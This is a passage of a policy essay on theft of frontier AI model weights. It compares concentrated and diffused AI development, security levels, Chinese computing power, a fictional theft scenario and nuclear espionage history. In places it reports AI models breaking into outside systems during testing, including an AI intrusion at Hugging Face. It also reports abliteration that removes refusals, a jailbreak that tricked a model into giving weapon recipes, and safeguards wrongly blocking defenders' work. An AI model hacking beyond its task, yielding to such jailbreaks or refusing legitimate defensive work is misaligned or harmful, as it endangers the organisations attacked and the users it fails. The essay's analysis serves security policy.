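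Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the frontier jumps shortly before an open release. yaroslavvb counts the months between each open release and the first closed model that scored as well. By this method GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it matched a version of GPT from March 2026. But by the time GLM-5.2 came out with a score of 51, the best closed model had reached 60 on the same index.

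Such a jump had just happened in hacking. AISI says that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances it had ever seen. It warns that the lag it measured for open models does not predict whether they will match these advances. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

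Published comparisons may also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. AISI's results may slightly understate open models' capabilities, since it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

This objection seriously weakens the claim that one theft matters little. Even if a thief would otherwise wait only months for a comparable model, what the thief could do in that time depends on how much more capable the stolen model is. This matters for hacking because AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can use a model with the same skills without safeguards, and a theft would take that time away. The claim is stronger where progress is gradual and a slightly weaker model can do nearly the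 same work.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI points out that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be larger than the public one.

Suppose open models are four months behind the public frontier, and a company has an internal model five months ahead of anything it sells. A thief who steals it gets a model nine months ahead of the best open one. The gap would be the same if five companies had equally good internal models, because a thief cannot use any of them without stealing it.

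Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that greatly speed up AI research. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks a lagging country could use one to leap ahead. He thinks an unreleased model that does nothing for research may be less worth stealing. His exception seems too narrow, since an unreleased model with unmatched hacking skills would be valuable to an attacker even if it had no effect on research.

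He also mentions that a thief might get only one chance, because developers would tighten their security after a theft, though he suspects there would be many chances. If there are few, a careful state would not use one on a model whose equal it could download in four months, but would wait for an internal model. In that case, the thefts that are pointless according to the argument from substitutes are the ones a capable thief is least likely to attempt.

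Competition may reduce the problem, because a company with four close rivals has a strong commercial reason to release a good model soon, while a lone leader can hold one back for longer. But companies also delay releases for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and they may do so more often as models become more dangerous.

### When the comparable models belong to rivals

Several developers can have equally good models even if a thief cannot use any of them. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) each had a model that scored above 155. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2. The scores are uncertain, so the true differences could be smaller.

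As in the example of five equal companies, an American developer would gain little by stealing from a competitor, and a Chinese one would gain more. The Chinese developer can use its own models and those that other Chinese companies publish, but Anthropic bars it from using Claude, and it cannot count on any American company to keep selling it access.

If a state stole a model from one of the four American companies, the other three would still limit what it could do next. The state would become the fifth holder of such a model, rather than one of two, as it would after stealing from a lone leader. It might catch up, but it would face four competitors with comparable models and probably more combined computing power. That matters if the four would act together against a common rival, but much less if the thief only wants to match the United States as a whole. In that case, the American lead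 over China shrinks by the same amount whichever company loses its weights and however many others have comparable models.

Countries outside the race have better access to models. Russia, Banerjee's example, can download Chinese open-weight models, so stealing a leading American model would gain it only the difference in capability between the two. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, Russia could keep running the models it had already downloaded, but each new American release would give it more reason to steal.

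## The case that theft does more harm when many hold dangerous models

People who worry mainly about misuse loss (the harm from giving a dangerous capability to someone who will use it) are not much reassured when many projects hold comparable models. Ten careful companies are no better than one at keeping a capability from a criminal gang, and the gang can steal it from any of the ten.

### The least protected holder

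Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous closed models. Nine would keep their weights safe for ten years, but the tenth would lose its weights to criminals in six months. The criminals would get the capability just as soon even if the other nine doubled their protection.

When several projects hold comparable models, the capability escapes as soon as one of them has its weights stolen. Adding another holder can make this happen sooner but can't delay it, unless the new holder draws thieves away from the others.

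Nobody knows these times in advance. The company with the weakest security is the most likely source of a leak, but a well-guarded one may also be unlucky or have a disloyal employee. Even if all the companies are equally secure, the chance that at least one loses its weights grows with the number of companies.

A leak does this kind of harm only before an open-weight model has the same capability. Suppose closed models become able to break into hospital systems in January, and an open-weight model matches them in July. Criminals gain four months if a thief publishes stolen weights in March, but nothing if the thief publishes them in August. A count of holders is therefore a poor guide to misuse unless it separates closed models from open ones.

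The harm also depends on how far the stolen weights spread. A thief who keeps them private arms only one group. Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The biological threat it was considering involved many people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any subject, was more likely to cause that than theft. This is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private, but much less so if the thief sells them or posts them online.

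### What each extra holder may do

A company can do harm with a dangerous model before anyone steals it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents made public between July and September 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found its three break-ins only after reviewing 141,000 test runs. If only one company had held a model this capable, such accidents would have had one source instead of four.

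A less careful holder, like a thief, may also strip out a model's safeguards. CBS News describes a method called abliteration, which alters a model so it stops refusing requests. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists more than 8,000 results for "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

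A thief could also sell access to the stolen model. Banerjee doubted that a thief could undercut OpenAI's prices, but criminals who want help with a serious attack cannot buy it from OpenAI. A thief who sold it to them would face little competition until an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

The thief also becomes a holder, and may guard the weights less well than the victim did. Suppose a state steals a model from a company at SL4 and gives it to a university laboratory at SL2. A criminal syndicate that could not have stolen the model from the company might be able to steal it from the laboratory, and the company would not know that the second copy existed. Officials of the state might also sell the model, as A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge designs that he had taken from the Netherlands. The model could spread in the same way after a theft from a lone leader, but when there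 are more holders, there are more places where the first theft could happen.

### What a leaked model could add

The clearest example from 2026 is the hacking of Hugging Face, which detected an intruder in its data-processing systems in July. OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers. A criminal with a copy of that model would have a tool that had already exploited such a vulnerability.

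Some of the other incidents are weaker evidence of what a thief would gain. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one break-in and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in two more. Ordinary criminals can do both without AI. But open-weight models were still months behind the best closed ones at hacking that autumn, so a leak of one of the closed models would have given criminals hacking abilities they could not get from a model they could download.

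The added harm from a leak is harder to judge in chemistry and biology. Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, mainly by convincing it that it was running in a secure test environment. CBS News reports that the model then produced recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin and a detailed plan for a biological attack. A recipe may be wrong, or useless to someone without laboratory skills. If it is right, criminals already have access to it for free, and a stolen model would add only the information it could provide beyond that recipe.

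Anthropic's policy suggests what that extra knowledge might be. One of its thresholds concerns models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns a well-funded team trying to design a new one. At present such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and Anthropic regards their scarcity as the main barrier. A leaked model that could do the specialist's work would remove that barrier.

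### Rules that depend on everyone else

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company plans to deal with dangerous capabilities. For each capability, it recommends a minimum security level, based on RAND's scale, for every developer whose model reaches that capability. "SL2+" means SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
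|---|---|---|
| Help people with few or moderate resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Greatly help with cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the weights, but automated defences and changes in society could limit the harm |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 | A thief could go on to build more powerful models, though the weights are only part of the system that produces the speed-up |
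| Do all the work of any AI research team at Google, at similar cost | SL4 | A theft could be catastrophic if there is no effective defence |

The reasoning about biological weapons does not account for the possibility that thieves will sell the weights they steal. A small terrorist group that could never steal weights from Google might buy them from someone who had.

Google DeepMind believes that its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier field applies them. It may also lower a model's recommended security level if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. That makes sense if the other models' weights are already public. But if those weights are only poorly guarded, criminals don't yet have the capability, and another poorly guarded model makes it more likely that they will get it.

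Google DeepMind may also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every company used this test, none would have to do better than the rest, even if all their models were easy to steal.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the industry-wide recommendations used to be commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

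Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry for models that could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons. Acting alone, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, known as ASL-3. Since May 2025, ASL-3 has not required protections that can stop sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic says that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That claim is about the speed of development, but it applies more directly to theft, since a thief needs to find only one developer with weak protections.

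Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on its competitors, which shows how a crowded field can weaken a company's commitments. These promises concern models that could replace its research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Anthropic promises that if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors also have such models and all of them can make that case, Anthropic promises to match their precautions. If even one cannot, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

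These promises may already matter. Anthropic has changed its stock market filing to say that it "has met" its threshold for accelerated AI development, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relies on another organisation's account of the filing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a similar estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

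Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With rivals so close, Anthropic could hardly rule out that one of them would soon have a similar model.

Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. The company was also setting up new computing systems for this purpose, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company in a close race can choose to slow down on its own, but the delay makes only Anthropic's weights safer. If criminals steal the weights of a rival's equally dangerous model, they get the capability anyway.

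Many developers may not have made comparable plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic's February rewrite, lists twelve companies that had published such a policy. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are not among them. A developer without a published policy may still have good security, but outsiders have less evidence to judge it by.

### Whether defenders can keep up

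People who favor many developers holding comparable models answer that defenders benefit from them too. A hospital's security team with a model as good as the thief's may find and repair flaws in the hospital's systems first. With several developers to choose from, the team is also less likely to be left without help if one refuses or shuts down.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company's staff tried to use Claude models to analyse the attack, but the safeguards wrongly flagged their work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. They turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports. The episode supports the defenders' case, but it also shows a problem with relying on closed models, because a thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy while defenders who pay for the same model must work within them.

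The companies that signed July's letter in favour of open models also argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Anthropic did not sign it, and Amodei disputed the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

A good model helps defenders only if they can act on what it finds. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may learn about a flaw months before it can fix it. In biology, there may be no way to repair a weakness once it is found. Google DeepMind cites the difficulty of building defences against some of these threats as a reason to fear a leak. The argument that good models help defenders is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

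Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more optimistic about how governments will respond. Like AISI, it treats the lag of open models as time to prepare, and it adds that AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The median number of deaths in the non-state biological attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero, so the first AI-assisted attacks will probably be small, it argues, and governments will then act quickly. The post acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

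A theft weakens this argument, because criminals who go straight to the best closed model may also skip the small attacks that were supposed to alert governments. A ban on new open-weight releases would then come too late to affect the stolen file.

### Hardware and marginal harm

Running the largest models takes more computing power than most criminals own. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. If a gang rents space in one, the provider may notice and cut it off.

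A lack of hardware probably keeps many small criminals from using a stolen model. But a gang that attacks one hospital at a time needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of customers, and a better-equipped thief could sell the gang access to the model. The need for hardware is also the same whether the thief robs a lone leader or one of ten projects, so it reduces losses from misuse in both worlds and doesn't make the one with many projects safer than the other.

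NTIA wanted officials to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. In July 2024 it concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government track how far open models trailed closed ones.

The argument from substitutes can mislead when each holder considers only its own weights. Each of ten companies with poor security could conclude that its own security matters little because the other nine might leak the same capability anyway. If all ten reasoned this way, a leak would be very likely.

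Anthropic has rules that partly guard against this mistake. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

NTIA also warned that evidence of serious risk may appear only after developers have built or released the models that pose it. A government that waits for this evidence may act too late to control the weights.

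### Lead loss and misuse loss compared

A single leak may cause more misuse when one project leads. If the leader is two years ahead of everyone else, a leak gives criminals a capability they would otherwise have waited two years for. When many developers are close together, one of them may publish an equally capable model within months, even without a leak. The case that theft does more harm when many hold dangerous models therefore depends on leaks coming sooner and more often, not on each leak being worse.

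The table compares the two worlds on the assumption that every holder has the same level of security.

| | Concentrated world | Diffused world |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead loss** | Large if the thief is a rival with the chips and staff to use the model | Small between near-equals, but still large if the thief is a state far behind all of them |
| **Misuse loss** | Potentially very large from one leak, because no substitute is due soon; only one holder to rob | If all the models are closed, large from the first leak, which is likely to come sooner because there are more holders to rob; close to zero if an equally capable open-weight model exists |

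## How far stolen weights carry a thief: computing power, know-how and research speed

A rival that steals the leader's model weights still has to run them and keep up as the leader improves its models. How much of the leader's advantage disappears depends on the rival's chips, its engineers, and its methods and data for building a successor.

### What a thief needs besides the file

Running one copy of the model takes little hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory. About 25 H100s could hold the two terabytes of weights in Dean's estimate, and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run the model. Many companies and universities own enough of these chips, and a wealthy criminal group could rent them.

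One copy may be enough for a criminal gang, but a rival that wants to speed up its research has to run many thousands of copies and test the ideas they produce. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, illustrates the proportions. At one stage its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best model, which write and test code, and 25 percent to run experiments.

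A thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's chips would need 60 percent of them to run as many copies of the model as OpenBrain. If it used the other 40 percent for experiments, it could run about a sixth as many experiments as OpenBrain. It would have as many AI researchers as OpenBrain, but most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

The thief needs skilled people too. At the same stage of the scenario, OpenBrain's research would slow by half without its human researchers, some of whom are still better than the AI at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

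Engineers also have to make the model run well on the thief's chips, which may differ from the victim's. Anthropic gets its computing power from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and both companies design their own chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that China has none of those chips. A thief in China who stole a Claude model set up for them would have to rewrite much of the software that runs it.

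A stolen model would be harder to run on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. But Huawei has published a paper on running large language models on CloudMatrix, a system that joins 384 of its chips, so these problems can be overcome. In an online discussion of the paper, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a defender of the AI Futures Project's forecasts estimated that the system was about half as cost-efficient as the hardware American companies can buy.

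This engineering work takes up most of the absorption time, *A*. There is no public record of a rival putting a stolen frontier model to work, so any figure for *A* is a guess. It could be short, judging by open-weight models, which cloud companies can offer to customers soon after release. But a developer that publishes weights usually publishes instructions as well, and a thief may have to work without them.

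Building the next model takes methods and data. As Banerjee argued, weights reveal little about how the developer trained them, but a stolen model can supply some of the data. OpenBrain fills three data centres with copies of one model that only write training material for its successor. A thief could do the same, without the question limits or the risk of losing its account that a company faces when it distils a rival's model through a paid service.

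The thief can also keep training the stolen model, which saves it from starting again. But eventually it will want a larger model or one with a different design, and it will have to develop the methods for that or steal them too.

### The gap in computing power

American officials worry most about theft by China, and estimates of China's computing power vary widely because they count different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, based on customs records and China's own production, that China had about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 and the United States had 72 percent.

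ChinaTalk, a newsletter and small think tank, estimated that all the AI chips China can use, including smuggled and rented ones, are equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of the world's total. China's supply has four parts, and some would be more useful than others to someone with a stolen model.

| Where the chips come from | H100 equivalents | Value for running a stolen model |
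|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | Probably higher than the number suggests |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | High, but Nvidia will not repair large installations |
| Made in China | 904,000 | Lower than the number suggests, because the software is weaker |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | Doubtful, because the owner might notice the stolen model |

The legal purchases include about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In arithmetic speed, they equal only about 224,000 H100s. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Running the model is the first thing a thief needs chips for, so the total may understate what China could do with a stolen one.

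The rented chips make up more than a third of the total, but a state that wanted to hide a theft would be reluctant to put the stolen model in someone else's data centre. It could still move ordinary work to the rented chips abroad and keep its chips at home for the stolen model.

Both the rented and the smuggled numbers are very uncertain. Epoch AI's own estimate of smuggling, which covers only chips that physically entered China, has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents and a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese AI systems as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems.

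Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in 2025, about half of them for research. If the Chinese government gathered a third of ChinaTalk's total for a single project, that project would have slightly more computing power than OpenAI used for research that year. OpenAI has probably grown a good deal since then, but China's national total still matters less than how much of it one project can use.

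China's largest sites are also small. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Chips scattered across small sites can run many separate copies of a stolen model, but they are less suited to training a large successor.

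The gap will probably widen if China has to rely on chips it makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar figures of 5 percent for 2025, 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027.

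Many of the people who quote such numbers have a stake in them. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues for keeping American export controls on chips. Chris McGuire, who explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* why he thinks Huawei cannot catch up, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants the government to tighten the controls. Its *2028* (2026) cites a study which found that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it did so.

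Nvidia loses Chinese sales because of the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Huawei, which sells competing chips, claims Chinese firms have largely overcome the American restrictions. Neither claim fits the production estimates, but outsiders made those estimates and could be wrong about Huawei's factories.

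Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* that computing power will matter more than models in the long run. He thinks a country can steal weights and copy methods, but its gains from AI depend on how much AI it can run. He put the rest of the world's advantage over China in computing power at 10 or 12 to 1, though his own organisation's count implies about 6 to 1. Even at the lower ratio, China could use a stolen model to match the quality of its rivals' AI but could run much less of it.

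### A scenario of theft by China

The AI Futures Project's scenario is the most detailed published account of what a rival might do with stolen weights. In it, OpenBrain leads its American competitors by three to nine months and DeepCent, the top Chinese company, by about six. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of its actual share. That year the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI companies into a single project led by DeepCent.

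Chinese leaders could steal OpenBrain's model Agent-1 in 2026, but they expect only one chance, since OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. They wait for Agent-2 and steal it in February 2027. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, which is the improvement in its methods, excluding gains from adding chips.

Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails. Its spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets from American companies, but it can do little with these secrets because it has no notable project of its own.

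OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes most American AI chips. Dean, who wrote the scenario's security forecast, expected even a top-priority government effort to need about a year to raise OpenBrain's security from level 3 to level 5.

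By August, DeepCent is running Agent-2 and has trained it further. China is two months behind. With its AI, DeepCent makes algorithmic progress 10 times as fast as human researchers would alone, and OpenBrain makes it 25 times as fast. DeepCent has almost all of China's computing power, but that is only 10 percent of the world's, while OpenBrain has 20 percent. Largely for this reason, DeepCent's research goes at about half OpenBrain's pace.

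The fall in China's lag from six months to two does not measure how much time the theft gained it. Without Agent-2, China might have fallen much further behind as OpenBrain sped up. But China also had a spy at OpenBrain until the summer, who passed on the design of the next model, Agent-3, so the stolen weights explain only part of its progress.

In August China has the research speed-up of 10 that OpenBrain had reached in June, so it is two months behind. In those two months OpenBrain has made at least as much algorithmic progress as human researchers alone would make in 20 months. The difference in ability may therefore be greater than it was before the theft, even though the lag in time is shorter.

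The theft also puts China ahead of OpenBrain's American competitors, which are about six months behind OpenBrain: the models they release in July approach what it had in January. The White House draws up a plan to take over the competitors' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead is in danger, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world computing power from 20 to 50 percent. In this story, a theft from one company could lead the United States to combine its AI work in a single project.

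This scenario is fictional, and its authors have always been unsure of its dates. In theScenario, an AI that can outdo the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, but in April 2025 their median forecasts for such an AI ranged from 2028 to 2030. They thought progress from there might be up to five times slower or faster than they described. Some events are already behind the scenario's schedule. In autumn 2026 China's leading AI companies were still competing with one another, months after the date the scenario gave for the start of their merger.

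Critics have also questioned how the scenario treats Chinese chips. In a discussion of Huawei's CloudMatrix, one critic wrote that the scenario's forecast of computing power almost completely ignored Chinese production. The scenario's defender replied that American companies were investing four or five times as much as Chinese ones, but thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030.

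One AI 2027 author later said that deciding how many thefts to include had been a close call, and that China might very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too. The scenario has only one theft for two main reasons. After the first, OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another much harder. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so a second theft would have gained it little for the extra effort. A reader who commented on a draft thought repeated thefts more likely, partly because developers were moving towards smaller models, which are easier to copy.

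The second reason is that a thief who has already stolen one model can use it as a substitute for the next, which makes the next one less worth stealing.

### How the gap changes after a theft

A simple model shows which of these quantities matter most. Its numbers are invented to make the comparison clear and are not a forecast.

This section measures progress in months of the leader's progress, so the leader always advances one month per month. Let *G* be its lead at the time of the theft and *A* the thief's absorption time. The thief's research speed, as a fraction of the leader's, is *r₀* without the stolen weights and *r* with them.

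After *T* months the leader has moved *T* months beyond the model it lost. The thief spends the first *A* months getting that model running and then improves it at speed *r*. With the theft, the gap is therefore

*T* − *r*(*T* − *A*).

Without the theft, the thief starts *G* months behind and advances at speed *r₀*, so the gap is

*T* + *G* − *r₀T*.

In the concentrated case below, the thief is far behind and its own models give its researchers little help. The stolen model doubles the thief's research speed relative to the leader's, but a shortage of chips still keeps it well below the leader's. In the diffused case, the thief's own models are nearly as good as the stolen one, so stealing it hardly changes the thief's speed.

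| | Concentrated world | Diffused world |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at the theft (*G*) | 18 months | 4 months |
| Absorption time (*A*) | 2 months | 2 months |
| Thief's speed without the weights (*r₀*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Thief's speed with the weights (*r*) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Gap after 12 months without the theft | 26.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Gap after 12 months with the theft | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| Months the theft saves the thief | 20.4 | 3.3 |

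The thief ends up about six months behind, whether one project leads or many hold comparable models. The formula for the gap after a theft does not include the original lead, *G*, because the thief starts again from the leader's own model. A leader with a longer lead therefore loses more of it in a theft and ends up no further ahead afterwards.

Most of the 20.4 months comes from the stolen model itself. When the thief gets the model running after two months, the thief is 2 months behind instead of 19.4, a gain of 17.4 months. Faster research over the next ten months saves another 3 months. In the diffused case, the model saves 2.8 months and the faster research saves half a month.

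Aschenbrenner puts more weight on faster research, and with different numbers he would be right. In the earlier example, where the thief had as many chips as the leader, faster research accounted for about two-thirds of what the theft saved over the year. So the more chips a thief has, the more it gains from a model that can do research.

The same effect can make a theft more serious when many developers hold comparable models. Suppose one of several close competitors has an internal model that greatly speeds up research, and the thief has nothing like it. If *r₀* is then 0.3 instead of 0.6, the theft saves the thief 6.9 months instead of 3.3, even though the lead at the time of the theft is still four months.

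As long as *r* is below 1, the leader pulls away again after the theft. In the diffused case, it regains its four-month lead in less than eight months. In the concentrated case, it needs three and a half years to regain its 18-month lead, and the models may become decisive before then.

The thief overtakes the leader only if *r* is greater than 1, meaning that it does research faster than the leader. If it took two months to absorb the stolen model and then worked at 1.2 times the leader's speed, it would draw level a year after the theft. To work faster than the leader, it would need the leader to slow down, or it would need more chips than the leader, which China does not have according to estimates for late 2026.

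The leader's faster research protects it much less if the thief can steal each new model. In the concentrated case, a thief that stole a new model every six months would never fall more than 4.4 months behind, even though the leader would pay for nearly all the progress.

The model holds both speeds constant, whereas in a scenario like the AI Futures Project's the leader keeps getting faster. It also measures only how good each side's best AI model is, not how many copies each side can run.

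### When a more competitive thief steals

Both thieves have the same absorption time in the two cases, but a thief from a strong AI industry would probably need less. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that a more competitive Chinese industry would adapt more quickly to stolen models and algorithmic secrets. Its engineers would already have run similar models on similar chips.

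If so, the diffused world has a disadvantage that the table does not show. Suppose the thief in the concentrated world needs six months to absorb the model and the thief in the diffused world needs only one. The first theft saves 18 months and the second about 4. Even if the second thief could run the model on the day of the theft, it would save only 4.6 months. Greenblatt's point therefore narrows the difference between the two worlds, but with these numbers it does not come close to reversing it.

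Absorption time matters more to whether a theft is worthwhile at all. In the diffused world, a thief that took six months to absorb the stolen model would save less than one month, and one that took much more than seven would do better to improve its own model. In the concentrated world, even a slow thief would gain a great deal.

That last result assumes that a thief far behind can run the model and keep improving it. But the shortages that leave a country 18 months behind may also stop it from using what it steals. Russia in the scenario is the extreme case. A lone leader therefore has most to fear from a rival that has many chips and good engineers but fell behind for another reason, such as starting late or missing one important method.

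Greenblatt does not expect leads to last long enough for much of this to matter. He thinks a model that made the labour of AI research ten times as fast would probably have security no better than level 3, so a determined state could easily steal it. He also expects thieves to get models that outperform top human experts, and thinks security will prevent theft only for AI well beyond that. He expects the United States to steal from DeepSeek, too, if the Chinese company took the lead and stopped publishing its weights.

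On this view, China and the United States will have roughly equal models whoever builds them first. They will still differ in chips, in how quickly they can absorb a stolen model and in how well they use their AI. Greenblatt considers chips the most important, since AI can help with the other two. A good enough stolen model could do much of the engineering needed to run it, so even a weak industry might absorb it quickly.

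He concludes that export controls are particularly important and that they must cover the chips that run models as well as the chips that train them. American rules, for example, allowed the sale of the H20 chip until April 2025 because its arithmetic was slow, even though it was well suited to running a finished model, including a stolen one.

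## What earlier thefts of technology did to the leader's advantage

Two nuclear thefts roughly match the concentrated and diffused worlds. In the 1940s, Soviet agents stole the design of the atomic bomb from the only project close to building one. In the 1970s, when five states already had nuclear arsenals and India had just tested a device, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs for machines that enrich uranium. Economists have also measured what industrial spying did for East Germany and what it costs American companies today.

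### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The most valuable Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation), the historian explains that Fuchs warned Soviet scientists about a property of plutonium they could not measure because they had no samples. Fuchs also described the American plutonium bomb in detail. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, was under pressure to work quickly and chose to copy that design for the first Soviet bomb.

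The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Without intelligence, it could have built one by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later, according to the best estimates in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book of the same name. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate that Klaus Fuchs's spying saved the project six months to two years. It also reports that in 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. A later CIA study found that the agency's analysts had not allowed for spying, so their forecast is a rough guide to when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without it.

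Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have continued their work without the stolen information, but more slowly. In 1941 they had worked out for themselves, with the help of a published British paper, that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. A CIA review of a biography of Fuchs therefore seems to overstate the spies' role when it calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration.

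The Soviet scientists' own accounts probably understate how much espionage helped them. Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from, so he passed it on as suggestions at meetings, and many of his colleagues thought he had remarkable intuition. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) quotes Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, as saying that espionage helped Soviet scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge".

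### What the Soviet Union still had to build

In August 1945 the Soviet Union had a stolen description of a working bomb, and Stalin gave the project unlimited resources, but building the bomb still took four years. In the earlier sum, the absorption time *A* was four years and the wait *W* would have been six or seven, so the theft saved two or three years.

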